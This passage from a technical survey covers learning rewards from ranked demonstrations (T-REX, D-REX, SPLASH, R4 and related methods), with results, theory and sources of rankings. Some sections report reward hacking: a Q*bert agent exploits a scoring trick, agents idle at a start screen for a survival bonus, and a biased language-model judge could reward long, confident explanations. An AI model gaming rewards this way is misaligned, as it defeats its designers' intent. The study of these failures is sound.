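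Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of human novices, again 12 per game and ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games:

| Game | Best novice | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

Brown and colleagues point out that Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies.

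### Comparing predicted and true returns

To test whether a learned reward extrapolates, Brown and colleagues plotted the predicted return of many trajectories against their true return. Some were the demonstrations and others were much better. If predicted return keeps rising with true return beyond the best demonstration, the network correctly ranks trajectories that are better than any it trained on.

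T-REX agents beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Space Invaders shows how this can happen. The observation with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left and the player's protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had ever cleared all the aliens. The reward network had evidently learned to link fewer aliens with better play and extrapolated to zero.

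The correlation was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, and the plots for these games were a poor guide to how well the agents did. The Pong agent did slightly better than the best demonstration and learned to prolong its games, the Q\*bert agent did 40 times better than the best demonstration, and the Hero agent scored zero.

A good plot is not a guarantee either. In the D-REX paper, the better trajectories in these plots came from agents that Brown and colleagues had trained for longer on the true reward, so those agents had no incentive to seek out situations that the learned reward overrates. An agent trained on the learned reward has that incentive and may end up in situations that none of the plotted trajectories cover.

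The predicted return is also a sum over steps, so in a game where better players last longer, even a constant positive reward would produce a rising plot. This doesn't affect Half Cheetah, because all its trajectories have 1,000 steps. Drawing such a plot also requires the true returns. Without them, a practitioner could hold out some of the better-ranked trajectories from training and check whether the network ranks them correctly.

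### Q*bert and Hero

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a set of steps while an enemy called Coily chases them. The T-REX agent learned to repeatedly lure Coily into jumping off the edge, scoring points each time, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The D-REX agent scored 22,544 in the same game, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points.

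The score of 32,346 therefore isn't evidence that the learned reward was accurate. The agent with a constant reward scored 17,074, and when Brown and colleagues replaced the correct ranking with error-prone judgements by paid workers, the T-REX agent's score roughly doubled to 66,082. Any reward that keeps the agent alive probably gives it time to find the trick by chance. The trick does increase the true reward, which is the game score, but a person who ranked the demonstrations by skill at Q*bert might not have wanted the agent to use it.

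In Hero, by contrast, the agent scored 0, even though the demonstrations included fairly competent play, the best of which scored 13,235. In this game, the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. The observation to which the network gave the lowest reward showed a bomb killing the player's character instead of destroying the wall, so the network had learned something sensible. Brown and colleagues could not interpret the observation with the highest reward. They suggest that the reward extrapolated poorly and that the game is more complex than the others.

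*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation for Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In a long game, two snippets may show different parts of the task, such as opening a path and carrying out a rescue, and it is unclear which is better. In Breakout, by contrast, almost any two snippets show the same activity.

### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

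In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove a theorem about when a learned reward is good enough. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, *R̂*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. The true reward is *R*\*(*s*) = *R̂*(*s*) + ε(*s*), so ε(*s*) is the error in state *s*. The agent has a higher expected return than the average demonstration if

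$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1 - \gamma}.$$

- *J*(π\*) is the expected true return, with discounting, of the best possible policy.
- *J*(*D*) is the average true return of the demonstrations.
- ε<sub>Φ</sub> measures how differently the trained agent and the best policy behave. For each feature, add up its discounted values along a trajectory and take the expected total under each policy. ε<sub>Φ</sub> is the largest gap between the two totals for any one feature.
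- ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest error, in either direction, in any state.
- γ is the discount factor.

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and the right side is an upper bound on the same gap for the trained agent.

With γ = 0.99, the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an error of 0.01 on every step can change a policy's return by at most 1. In the worst case, the learned reward underestimates the best policy's return by 1 and overestimates the agent's by 1, and the agent's true return is 2 lower than the best policy's.

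Suppose the best policy has a return of 60, the demonstrations average 50, and ε<sub>Φ</sub> is 3. The agent then falls short of the best policy by at most 3 + 2 = 5, so its return is at least 55. If the largest error were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the right side would be 13. That exceeds the 10-point gap between the best policy and the demonstrations, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent outperforms them. A longer horizon has a similar effect. With γ = 0.999, an error of 0.01 can lower the return by up to 20.

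The ε<sub>Φ</sub> term can make the condition stricter than necessary, because two policies may behave very differently and still be equally good. If the agent has found the best policy for the learned reward, the term drops out, because no other policy has a higher learned return and any shortfall must come from errors in the reward.

The theorem fits the pattern in the experiments, where weak demonstrators left a lot of room for improvement, but it is hard to apply to a new task. The left side requires the true return of the best policy, and anyone who could compute that wouldn't need a learned reward. The right side requires the largest error over all states, including those that no demonstration reached. With γ = 0.99, a single state with an error of 1 raises the bound by 200, even if the agent never visits it. Harmless errors also raise the bound. Comparisons between equally long snippets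 don't determine the zero point of the reward, so the learned reward could be too high by 0.5 everywhere. This adds 100 to the bound, although in a task that never ends it leads to exactly the same behaviour.

The average error on held-out data is easier to measure, but it can mislead. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees a policy close to the best one, but they also show that a reward with a low error on its data can still produce a policy far below the best. The main reason is that training moves the agent away from the situations in the data. One remedy is to keep correcting the reward during training. *Imitating the Imperfect* first learns a score from the demonstrators' identities instead of a ranking, then repeatedly refits it using the agent's own attempts.

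### Correct comparisons can still produce the wrong reward

A guarantee of improvement over the demonstrations is weaker than a guarantee that the method finds the right reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the theory behind T-REX and D-REX, and gives an example where the fitted reward is wrong even though every comparison is correct.

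In the example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. There are four demonstrators:

- One always picks the first action.
- Two nearly always pick the second action, but pick the first, say, 5% of the time.
- One always picks the third action.

The data contain three comparisons, in which each of the other demonstrators beats the one who picks the third action. Kim and colleagues require the learned rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons favour demonstrators who mostly pick the second action, and the best fit gives that action a reward of 1 and the others 0. An agent trained on this reward always picks the second action and earns a true return of 0, while the demonstrations average 0.275.

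The example depends on two missing comparisons, those between the best demonstrator and each of the two middle ones. If they are added to the loss, the best fit gives the entire reward to the first action. T-REX samples its pairs from the full ranking, so it would normally include them. The example also depends on a limit on the total reward, which T-REX does not have. Still, it shows that correct labels are not enough, because the choice of comparisons also affects which behaviour the reward favours.

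### Longer tasks

The robots in the 2019 experiments repeat one movement, and most of the Atari games repeat a short cycle of shooting or hitting. A 50-step snippet of Half Cheetah shows the whole task many times. Crowley and colleagues tested a longer task with an opponent. In their simulated game of capture-the-flag, two teams of two boats try to take each other's flag and bring it home without getting tagged.

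They started from D-REX, which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random behaviour to it, and ranks the resulting trajectories by how little randomness they contain. They then made four changes for their method, SPLASH:

- It compares full games instead of snippets, keeping one observation in every 40 to save computation.
- It discards a pair if the supposedly better game has a lower score or a worse result.
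- It adds a loss term that pushes the reward at the end of a won game above the reward at the start, and the reward at the end of a lost game below it.
- It penalises sudden jumps in the reward from one observation to the next.

The third change addresses a problem with the rule that T-REX and D-REX use for Atari, which requires the better game's snippet to start no earlier than the worse game's. If both teams of demonstrators lose, the rule can pair the end of the narrower loss, when the team is already behind, with the start of the heavier loss, when the score is still level. The losing position is then labeled as better. Across many such pairs, the reward at the start of a game becomes a lower bound, so the learned reward can't properly reflect a team falling behind.

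To test extrapolation, Crowley and colleagues trained the reward only on games in which at least half of the choices were random and the score was at most 2. They then compared predicted and true returns on better games. SPLASH's predictions were much closer to the true returns than D-REX's. Within a game, SPLASH's reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's reward was mostly noise.

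SPLASH had more information than D-REX because it used the game's score to discard misleading pairs. The reward network's input also included the number of captures by each team, whereas Brown and colleagues blanked out the score in their Atari experiments. The D-REX network had the same input here, however, and still did badly. More importantly, Crowley and colleagues did not train an agent on the learned reward. Real boats played three games on the Charles River in Boston, with one win, one loss and one draw, but they used the policy that imitates the human demonstrations. SPLASH therefore made better predictions on a longer task, but the experiments don't show that an agent can use those predictions to outperform its demonstrators.

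Work on robot arms has gone further with training agents. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a general reward model on over a million trajectories from robots, people and simulations. The model learns from successful demonstrations to estimate how much of a task is complete at each moment. It also learns to judge which of two trajectories does the task better, so it can use failed attempts too. The researchers tested how well the model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.31 without comparisons, 0.54 with them, and 0.64 when the training data also included failed attempts.

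Liang and colleagues then used Robometer's rewards to improve a robot policy that other researchers had pretrained. On a one-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70%, with a separate vision-language model first splitting the task into stages and Robometer deciding when to move from one to the next. Each rate comes from 20 attempts. The higher rates show that the robot became more reliable, but not necessarily that it did the task better than the best demonstration.

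*GORDON* (2026), which learns rewards from unranked demonstrations, reports the same difficulty. A single learned reward for the full task was enough to train an agent on short tasks, but generally not on long ones. Some comparison methods could open a drawer or a box but failed to complete the rest of the task.

How far an agent can surpass its demonstrations thus seems to depend less on the number of steps in the task than on whether progress is measured the same way throughout. A single reward learned from rankings can take an agent well past its demonstrations when progress means moving faster or breaking more bricks. For tasks whose stages must happen in order, recent systems add information about the stages, and neither SPLASH nor Robometer shows an agent exceeding its best demonstration on such a task.

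## Where do the rankings come from, and how accurate must they be?

In most of their T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by true return. This is convenient for testing the method, but anyone who can compute the true return already has a reward to train on. In practice, the ranking has to come from people who watch recordings, the dates of a learner's attempts, noise that researchers add on purpose, the order of frames in a video, the final result, or a language model. Each of these sources requires an assumption that links the order to quality, and each puts some pairs in the wrong order. The harm depends on how many pairs are wrong and whether the errors share a cause.

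### Random and systematic errors

Brown and colleagues measured how much random ranking error T-REX tolerates on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They took the nine worst demonstrations in their correct order, repeatedly swapped neighbours at random, and counted how many of the 36 pairs ended up in the wrong order. Average performance over nine runs at each noise level held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong, then declined gradually.

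Swapping neighbours is a fairly gentle test because it only reverses trajectories that are next to each other in quality. A few swaps never put the worst demonstration above the best, a mistake that a careless human rater could make.

The Bradley–Terry loss explains why the method tolerates some wrong labels. Suppose the labels on a given kind of comparison are right 85% of the time. The loss on those comparisons is lowest when the network gives the better snippet an 85% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 in predicted return. If the labels are right only 60% of the time, the lead shrinks to 0.4, and at 50% it disappears. Random errors therefore shrink the differences in predicted return between good and bad behaviour but do not reverse them.

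Errors with a common cause have a different effect. Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs of clips of a running robot, and the true reward is speed. In 850 pairs, both robots have the same posture, and the rater correctly picks the faster one. In the other 150, the slower robot is upright and the faster one is hunched, and the rater always picks the upright one. The labels are 85% accurate, as before, but a reward that gives upright posture more weight than speed fits all 1,000 of them. An agent trained on that reward will run slowly and upright if it can't be both fast and upright.

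More labels from the same rater would only confirm this reward. A test on held-out labels would not reveal the problem either, because the reward would predict those perfectly too. If the errors were random, even the true reward would disagree with about 15% of the labels. Agreement with the rater is therefore a poor measure of whether the learned reward is right.

Random errors average out only over enough independent judgements, and cutting the trajectories into more snippets does not add any.

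### People who compare recordings

Brown and colleagues tested human rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers saw pairs of videos from the 12 demonstrations of an Atari game, with a short description of the game's goal. They chose the better video or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped a pair if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

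| Game | Accuracy of the labels | Best demonstration | T-REX with workers' labels | T-REX with the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
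| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 |

T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Two of these, Q\*bert and Beam Rider, provide little evidence about the labels, because an agent that receives a constant reward also beats the best demonstration there by a wide margin. Hero is also uninformative, because its agent failed even with the correct ranking.

In Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, where 80% to 88% of the labels were right, the agents scored within 15% of agents trained on the correct ranking. The Pong labels were almost as accurate as the Seaquest labels, but the Pong agent's score fell from −2 to −13, so no single level of accuracy is enough for every task. In Enduro, 34 of 58 labels were right, a result that random guessing would match or beat about one time in eight, and the agent scored almost nothing.

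If five workers make mistakes independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Six answers per pair still left Enduro at 59% accuracy, so the workers must have been close to guessing or have made the same mistakes. Brown and colleagues consider these accuracies a worst case, because the workers had not produced the demonstrations and some may have clicked at random to get paid.

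Human comparisons work if viewers can see what matters and judge it by the designer's standard. They become unreliable when the important quantity is invisible, such as the strain on a robot's motors, or when viewers favor something more noticeable, as in the example of the upright robot.

### Ratings

A person can also rate each trajectory separately, for example as bad, neutral or good. Any two trajectories with different ratings then form a ranked pair. If 100 trajectories fall evenly into four classes, 100 ratings are enough to order 3,750 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Ratings also contain information that comparisons lack, since a rater can mark both trajectories in a pair as bad.

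Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a method for learning from ratings called R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL). At each training step, R4 picks one trajectory from each of the *n* classes, computes their predicted returns and ranks them from 0 to *n* − 1. The loss is the average squared difference between a trajectory's predicted rank R̂ and its rating *c*:

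$$L = \frac{(\hat R_1 - c_1)^2 + (\hat R_2 - c_2)^2 + \dots + (\hat R_n - c_n)^2}{n}.$$

Suppose a person has rated three trajectories 1, 2 and 0, and the network predicts ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The network ranks the best trajectory correctly but reverses the other two, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67.

An ordinary rank stays constant until one return overtakes another, so it provides no gradient to learn from. R4 therefore uses a smoothed ranking, whose values change gradually with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and a smoothed ranking might give 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

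An earlier method by White and others (2024) assigns each class a fixed interval of returns and pulls every trajectory in the class towards the middle of that interval. This can rule out the reward the rater has in mind, because two "good" trajectories need not be equally good. R4 lets returns vary freely within a class. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that correctly order every pair of trajectories from different classes.

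The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the rater's reward, and that the smoothed ranks are close enough to the ordinary ones. The guarantee covers only the order of the rated trajectories. Many reward functions can produce that order and still give different values to unrated behaviour.

In simulations with error-free ratings, R4 learned faster or reached higher returns than White's method on all three tasks that Kharyal and colleagues tested with a fixed dataset. They also compared R4 with White's method and three methods that learn from pairwise preferences on six tasks in which the ratings arrived during training. R4 achieved the highest final return on four. One rating counted as much as one comparison toward the feedback budget, so the simulated rater looked at twice as many trajectories for the preference methods.

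Eight people then rated clips of two simulated robots, giving 100 ratings each per robot. They chose their own number of classes, which ranged from 4 to 12, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, so the assumption of error-free ratings did not hold. Still, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones and clearly outperformed White's method. The participants reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the study did not include pairwise comparisons, so it does not show that people give better information by rating than by comparing.

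Ratings depend on the rater keeping the same standard. Someone who becomes stricter as the robot improves may give an early attempt a higher rating than a later one that is better. This systematic error affects every pair that combines an early attempt with a late one. To limit the problem, R4 can change its classes during training. It starts with several classes for poor attempts, then merges them into one low class when better attempts appear.

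### The order in which a learner made its attempts

If a learner improves with practice, its later attempts are usually better than its earlier ones, so they can be ranked by when they were made. Brown and colleagues tested this with the same robot demonstrations as before, which came from an agent in training. They ranked the demonstrations by when the agent produced them instead of by true return.

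The results were about as good as with the correct ranking. With 24 demonstrations of Half Cheetah, the T-REX agent covered 155 metres on average, compared with 143 for the correct ranking and 90 for the best demonstration. But its distance varied much more than with the correct ranking, with a standard deviation of 57 metres instead of 4. On Hopper, the agents travelled 10.7 to 11.4 metres, always further than the best demonstration but less far than with the correct ranking in two of three cases. T-REX failed again on Ant with 40 demonstrations, where the agent covered 1.3 metres and the best demonstration covered 55.

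The experiment still depended on the true reward, because the agent that produced the demonstrations had trained on it and the researchers had used it to select which demonstrations to include. The method would be more useful for learning from a person practising a task for which nobody has written a reward.

A learner's later attempts are sometimes worse than its earlier ones, so ranking them by time introduces errors, but these are mostly random. Once the learner stops improving, the order of its later attempts contains no information about their quality. Anything else that changes steadily over time is a more serious problem. If somebody films a person practising over one afternoon, the fading daylight predicts the order of the videos perfectly, and a network trained on the images could learn to reward darkness.

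### Adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) needs neither a ranking nor a learner that improves. It creates worse versions of the demonstrations, so the order is known in advance. Brown and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations by predicting the demonstrator's action in each state. This is **behavioural cloning**.
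2. Choose a series of noise levels between 0 and 1. At noise level ε, the cloned policy acts normally with probability 1 − ε and picks a random action with probability ε.
3. Record several trajectories at each noise level.
4. Rank every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more.
5. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train an agent on it.

For each robot, Brown and colleagues used a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, 20 noise levels and 5 trajectories per level. For each Atari game, they used 10 demonstrations, 5 noise levels and 20 trajectories per level. Both setups give D-REX 100 ranked trajectories without any human judgement. Unlike T-REX, D-REX requires the demonstrator's actions, because behavioural cloning learns from them. It also requires a simulator, or a robot that can safely act at random.

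The ranking is informative if the cloned policy is clearly better than random behaviour. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost never the best. The probability of a mistake on any step is then

$$p_\epsilon = 1 - \beta(1 - \epsilon).$$

With β = 0.6, the clone makes about 400 mistakes in 1,000 steps without noise, 430 at ε = 0.05 and 580 at ε = 0.3. If mistakes are independent, a full trajectory without noise will have fewer of them than one at ε = 0.05 about 91% of the time. In 50-step snippets, the averages are 20 and 21.5, and the noisier snippet has fewer mistakes in more than a third of pairs. When the noise levels are 0 and 0.3, this happens in only about 3% of pairs. For the robots, Brown and colleagues therefore discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which they found made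 training more stable.

Counting mistakes is a simplification, because one wrong action can make a robot fall while a hundred others have no effect. The researchers therefore also measured the true returns at each noise level. On average, returns fell almost steadily as noise increased.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
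| Half Cheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

The D-REX agent beat the best demonstration on all nine tasks except Pong. As with T-REX, these results come from the best of three training runs, and Enduro and Seaquest are the strongest evidence among the games. On Half Cheetah, the agent succeeded even though the clone did much worse than the demonstration it was copying, which shows that the method can work with a poor clone.

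A ranking of real attempts can still be more valuable. In Breakout and Enduro, D-REX started from better demonstrations than T-REX, but its agents scored less than half as much as T-REX's. In Beam Rider, D-REX's agents scored more than twice as much.

D-REX also required some knowledge of the games. Without it, the learned reward often gave the agent a small bonus just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it. For each game, Brown and colleagues therefore added four recordings of a player doing nothing for 500 steps and ranked them below everything else. They note that this would be wrong in a very risky task, where doing nothing may be the best choice.

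The most important systematic error is that D-REX can reward a demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones, because noise disrupts both. If a driver brakes unnecessarily before every bend, the cloned policy does too, and adding random actions disrupts the habit. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise higher, so braking before bends is most common in the top-ranked trajectories, and the learned reward favours it.

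*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* estimates how much each noise level lowers the return, instead of only ranking trajectories by noise. The method first learns a rough reward from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and uses it to estimate the returns of the noisy trajectories. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating noise to return and trains the final reward to match the curve. If a robot falls over immediately at any noise level above 0.5, trajectories at 0.6 and 0.9 are equally bad. The curve is flat there, so they get nearly the same target, whereas D-REX would rank the 0.6 trajectory higher. However, errors in the rough reward carry over to the curve, and that reward is learned from the same imperfect demonstrations.

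### The order of frames within a video

A video of somebody opening a drawer contains a ranking of its own: in later frames, the drawer is usually further open. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, used this order to train robot arms from videos, without any record of the actions. They fit a network to pairs of frames from the same video with the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the later frame as the better one. T-REX compares sums of scores over snippets, whereas here the network compares two single frames. Its output *û*(*s*) therefore measures how far the task has progressed in state *s*. A sigmoid turns it into the probability that the frame is ahead of the start of the video:

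$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\hat u(s)}}.$$

The method assumes that the person in the video makes steady progress, which is reasonable for a competent demonstration of a short task. But if the person drops an object and picks it up again, the frames after the mistake rank above those before it. The order is also meaningless for repetitive tasks such as running, where the same posture recurs every fraction of a second. In a failed attempt, the last frames may be the worst. Robometer, the general reward model for robots, avoids this limitation by also comparing whole trajectories, so it could learn from failures.

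Because the network trains only on successful videos, its scores for other situations are unreliable. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. The network gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had visited, and an agent that always moved towards a higher score would not necessarily reach the goal. They therefore train a classifier *D*(*s*) to distinguish frames in the demonstrations from frames that the agent produces, and combine the two:

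$$\hat r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha \left(\log D(s) - \log(1 - D(s))\right).$$

The first term rewards progress. The second, weighted by α, penalises the agent for entering situations unlike those in the demonstrations. This penalty protects the agent from unreliable scores but also discourages it from finding a better way to do the task. Rank2Reward therefore uses rankings to make the reward dense, but loses most of the extrapolation that T-REX is meant to provide.

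On eight simulated tasks from Meta-World, Rank2Reward learned clearly better than the alternatives on four, and another method did better on two. On a real robot arm, the researchers compared it with GAIL, an imitation method that uses a similar classifier but no measure of progress. Both could reach for a target and push an object, although Rank2Reward was more precise. Only Rank2Reward succeeded at pushing around an obstacle, opening a drawer and drawing. When sweeping objects off a table, it left none behind, while GAIL left 60%. Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice on the robot.

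### Final results

Many tasks end with a result that anyone can check, such as a win or a loss. The result is a sparse reward, but it also ranks complete attempts, and a dense reward can be fitted to that ranking. (A formal description of the task, such as an automaton that tracks which steps are complete, can supply a ranking in the same way.)

In *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2026) tested this on teams of agents. They used nine battle scenarios from the SMACv2 benchmark, in which a team learns only at the end whether it has won. Their method, IMAP, compares pairs of completed episodes, treats the one with the better result as preferred and discards ties. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward for every step and keeps updating that reward as the team improves. IMAP also divides the reward among the agents, so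 that each learns from its own contribution.

One comparison method, which is closer to T-REX, uses the same pairs of episodes but fits an ordinary reward network and gives all agents the same feedback. It outperformed training directly on wins and losses in all nine scenarios. In five-against-five battles with one of the game's three armies, the two methods that trained directly on the results won 0% and 12% of the time, the ordinary reward network won 27%, and full IMAP won 44%. The comparisons between episodes contain no information beyond the results, so the advantage must come from having a reward at every step.

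Here the ranking is correct by definition, because the result of a battle is the true reward. It is a less reliable guide to the quality of individual moves, since a team can play well and lose to a lucky opponent, but this luck averages out over many battles. Too little variation in the results is harder to deal with. When a team loses every battle, all the battles rank equally and there is nothing to learn from. When it wins nearly all of them, most battles also rank equally, because a win-or-loss result doesn't distinguish a narrow victory from an easy one.

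### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two trajectories from a text description of what happened, which removes most of the human work. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge simulated four-legged robots on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. They had it compare each pair of trajectories separately on three criteria: how well the robot follows the commanded speed, how stable its body is and how smoothly it moves. They asked several times for each criterion and took the majority answer.

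To check the judgements, they compared them with a reward written by an expert on 100 pairs of trajectories.

| How the language model ranked the pairs | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall ranking | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, a ranking for each criterion | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| A separate prompt for each criterion, asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

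Overall accuracy is measured against the expert's full reward, and the other figures against only the part for each criterion, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Separate prompts still clearly improve accuracy within the speed and stability columns. Repeated questions seem to have helped less. When Chen and colleagues asked only once per ranking, the robot learned slightly more slowly at first but ended up walking almost as well, and asking more than three times made no visible difference. A majority vote removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it can't correct a language model that makes the same error about stability every time.

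Robots trained on these judgements followed speed commands as well as robots trained on the expert's reward, and better on some terrains. They also kept their bodies steadier on flat ground. An earlier method that uses a single overall preference, with an accuracy of 68%, failed to produce useful walking without an additional hand-written reward.

The researchers still had to choose by hand how to combine the three learned scores. They weighted speed at 1.5, stability at 1, and smoothness at 0.1, which they raised to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. The language model judged which robot was steadier, but the researchers decided how much steadiness should count relative to speed. The difficulty of setting such trade-offs is one reason people learn rewards. However, the results changed little as long as speed and stability counted for more than smoothness.

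In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues at IBM (2026) applied T-REX to language-model agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, a task for which recordings are scarce and many end in failure. They first translated each recorded investigation into a sequence of simplified states and actions. They suggest ranking the investigations by scores from another language model, which evaluates either the diagnosis or the overall quality of the reasoning. T-REX fits a reward to the ranking, and a policy trained on that reward recommends what to examine next. The researchers add the recommendation to the agent's prompt, so the agent's language model needs no further training. They report consistent improvements over the original agents.

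Yang and colleagues argue that the judge's scores need not be precise, because T-REX uses only their order and tolerates noise in it. The Hopper experiment supports this for random errors. But a judge may prefer long, confident explanations to short, correct ones, and the reward would then teach the agent to investigate in ways that produce long, confident explanations. Testing the judge on past incidents with known causes could reveal this bias, provided someone checks what the wrongly ranked pairs have in common as well as counting them.

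## Can a ranking express an objective that depends on history?

A ranking can express an objective that depends on history, because a person ranking complete trajectories can consider everything that happened in them, including the order of events. In a game with a locked treasure, for example, they can rank a player who took the key and then reached the treasure above one who reached the treasure before finding the key. *RLAF* (2025) ranks trajectories by how many subtasks the agent completed in the required order and how close it came to completing the next one.

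A ranking can express an objective that depends on history, but T-REX can't necessarily learn that objective from the ranking. T-REX scores one observation at a time and adds up the scores, and for many history-dependent objectives no set of scores reproduces the ranking. More data or a larger network doesn't help. The state has to include a record of the relevant past.

### Markovian and non-Markovian rewards

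The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward. The probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward with this property is **Markovian**.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, dropped this assumption for the reward. In their **non-Markovian reward decision process** (NMRDP), the states, actions and transition probabilities are the same as in an MDP, but the reward at step *n* is a function of all the states so far. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum

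$$V_\pi(s_0) = E\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n R(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)\right].$$

Their example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. If the state records only where the robot and the coffee are, the state is the same after requested and unrequested deliveries, so no function of that state can reward one and not the other. The right action may also depend on the past, so a policy in an NMRDP chooses actions based on the full history.

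Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. The coffee reward becomes Markovian if the robot's state contains a list of open requests. Conversely, when Brown and colleagues blanked out the inventory display in Hero, any reward that depended on what the player was carrying became history-dependent for the reward network.

### The key and the treasure

A two-state example is enough to prove the limit. Suppose the states are *K* (the agent is at the key) and *T* (the agent is at the treasure), and each trajectory lasts two steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the treasure if it has already visited the key, and 0 otherwise. The trajectory (*K*, *T*) has a return of 1, and the other three, (*T*, *K*), (*K*, *K*) and (*T*, *T*), tie for last place with a return of 0.

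T-REX adds up scores without discounting. For any reward *r* that depends only on the state,

$$r(K) + r(T) = r(T) + r(K).$$

The trajectories (*K*, *T*) and (*T*, *K*) therefore always have the same predicted return. The Bradley–Terry model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred, so the loss on this pair stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 however long the network trains.

The other two comparisons contradict each other. Ranking (*K*, *T*) above (*K*, *K*) requires *r*(*T*) > *r*(*K*), while ranking it above (*T*, *T*) requires *r*(*K*) > *r*(*T*). The total loss on all three comparisons is lowest, at 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08, when the two rewards are equal. A reward of 0 everywhere has the same loss, so T-REX learns nothing from this ranking, even though the ranking is complete and correct.

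Discounting breaks the tie but leaves a contradiction. With a constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1, ranking (*K*, *T*) above (*T*, *K*) requires

$$r(K) + \gamma r(T) > r(T) + \gamma r(K), \quad\text{so}\quad r(K) > r(T).$$

Ranking (*K*, *T*) above (*K*, *K*) requires

$$r(K) + \gamma r(T) > r(K) + \gamma r(K), \quad\text{so}\quad r(T) > r(K).$$

No reward satisfies both.

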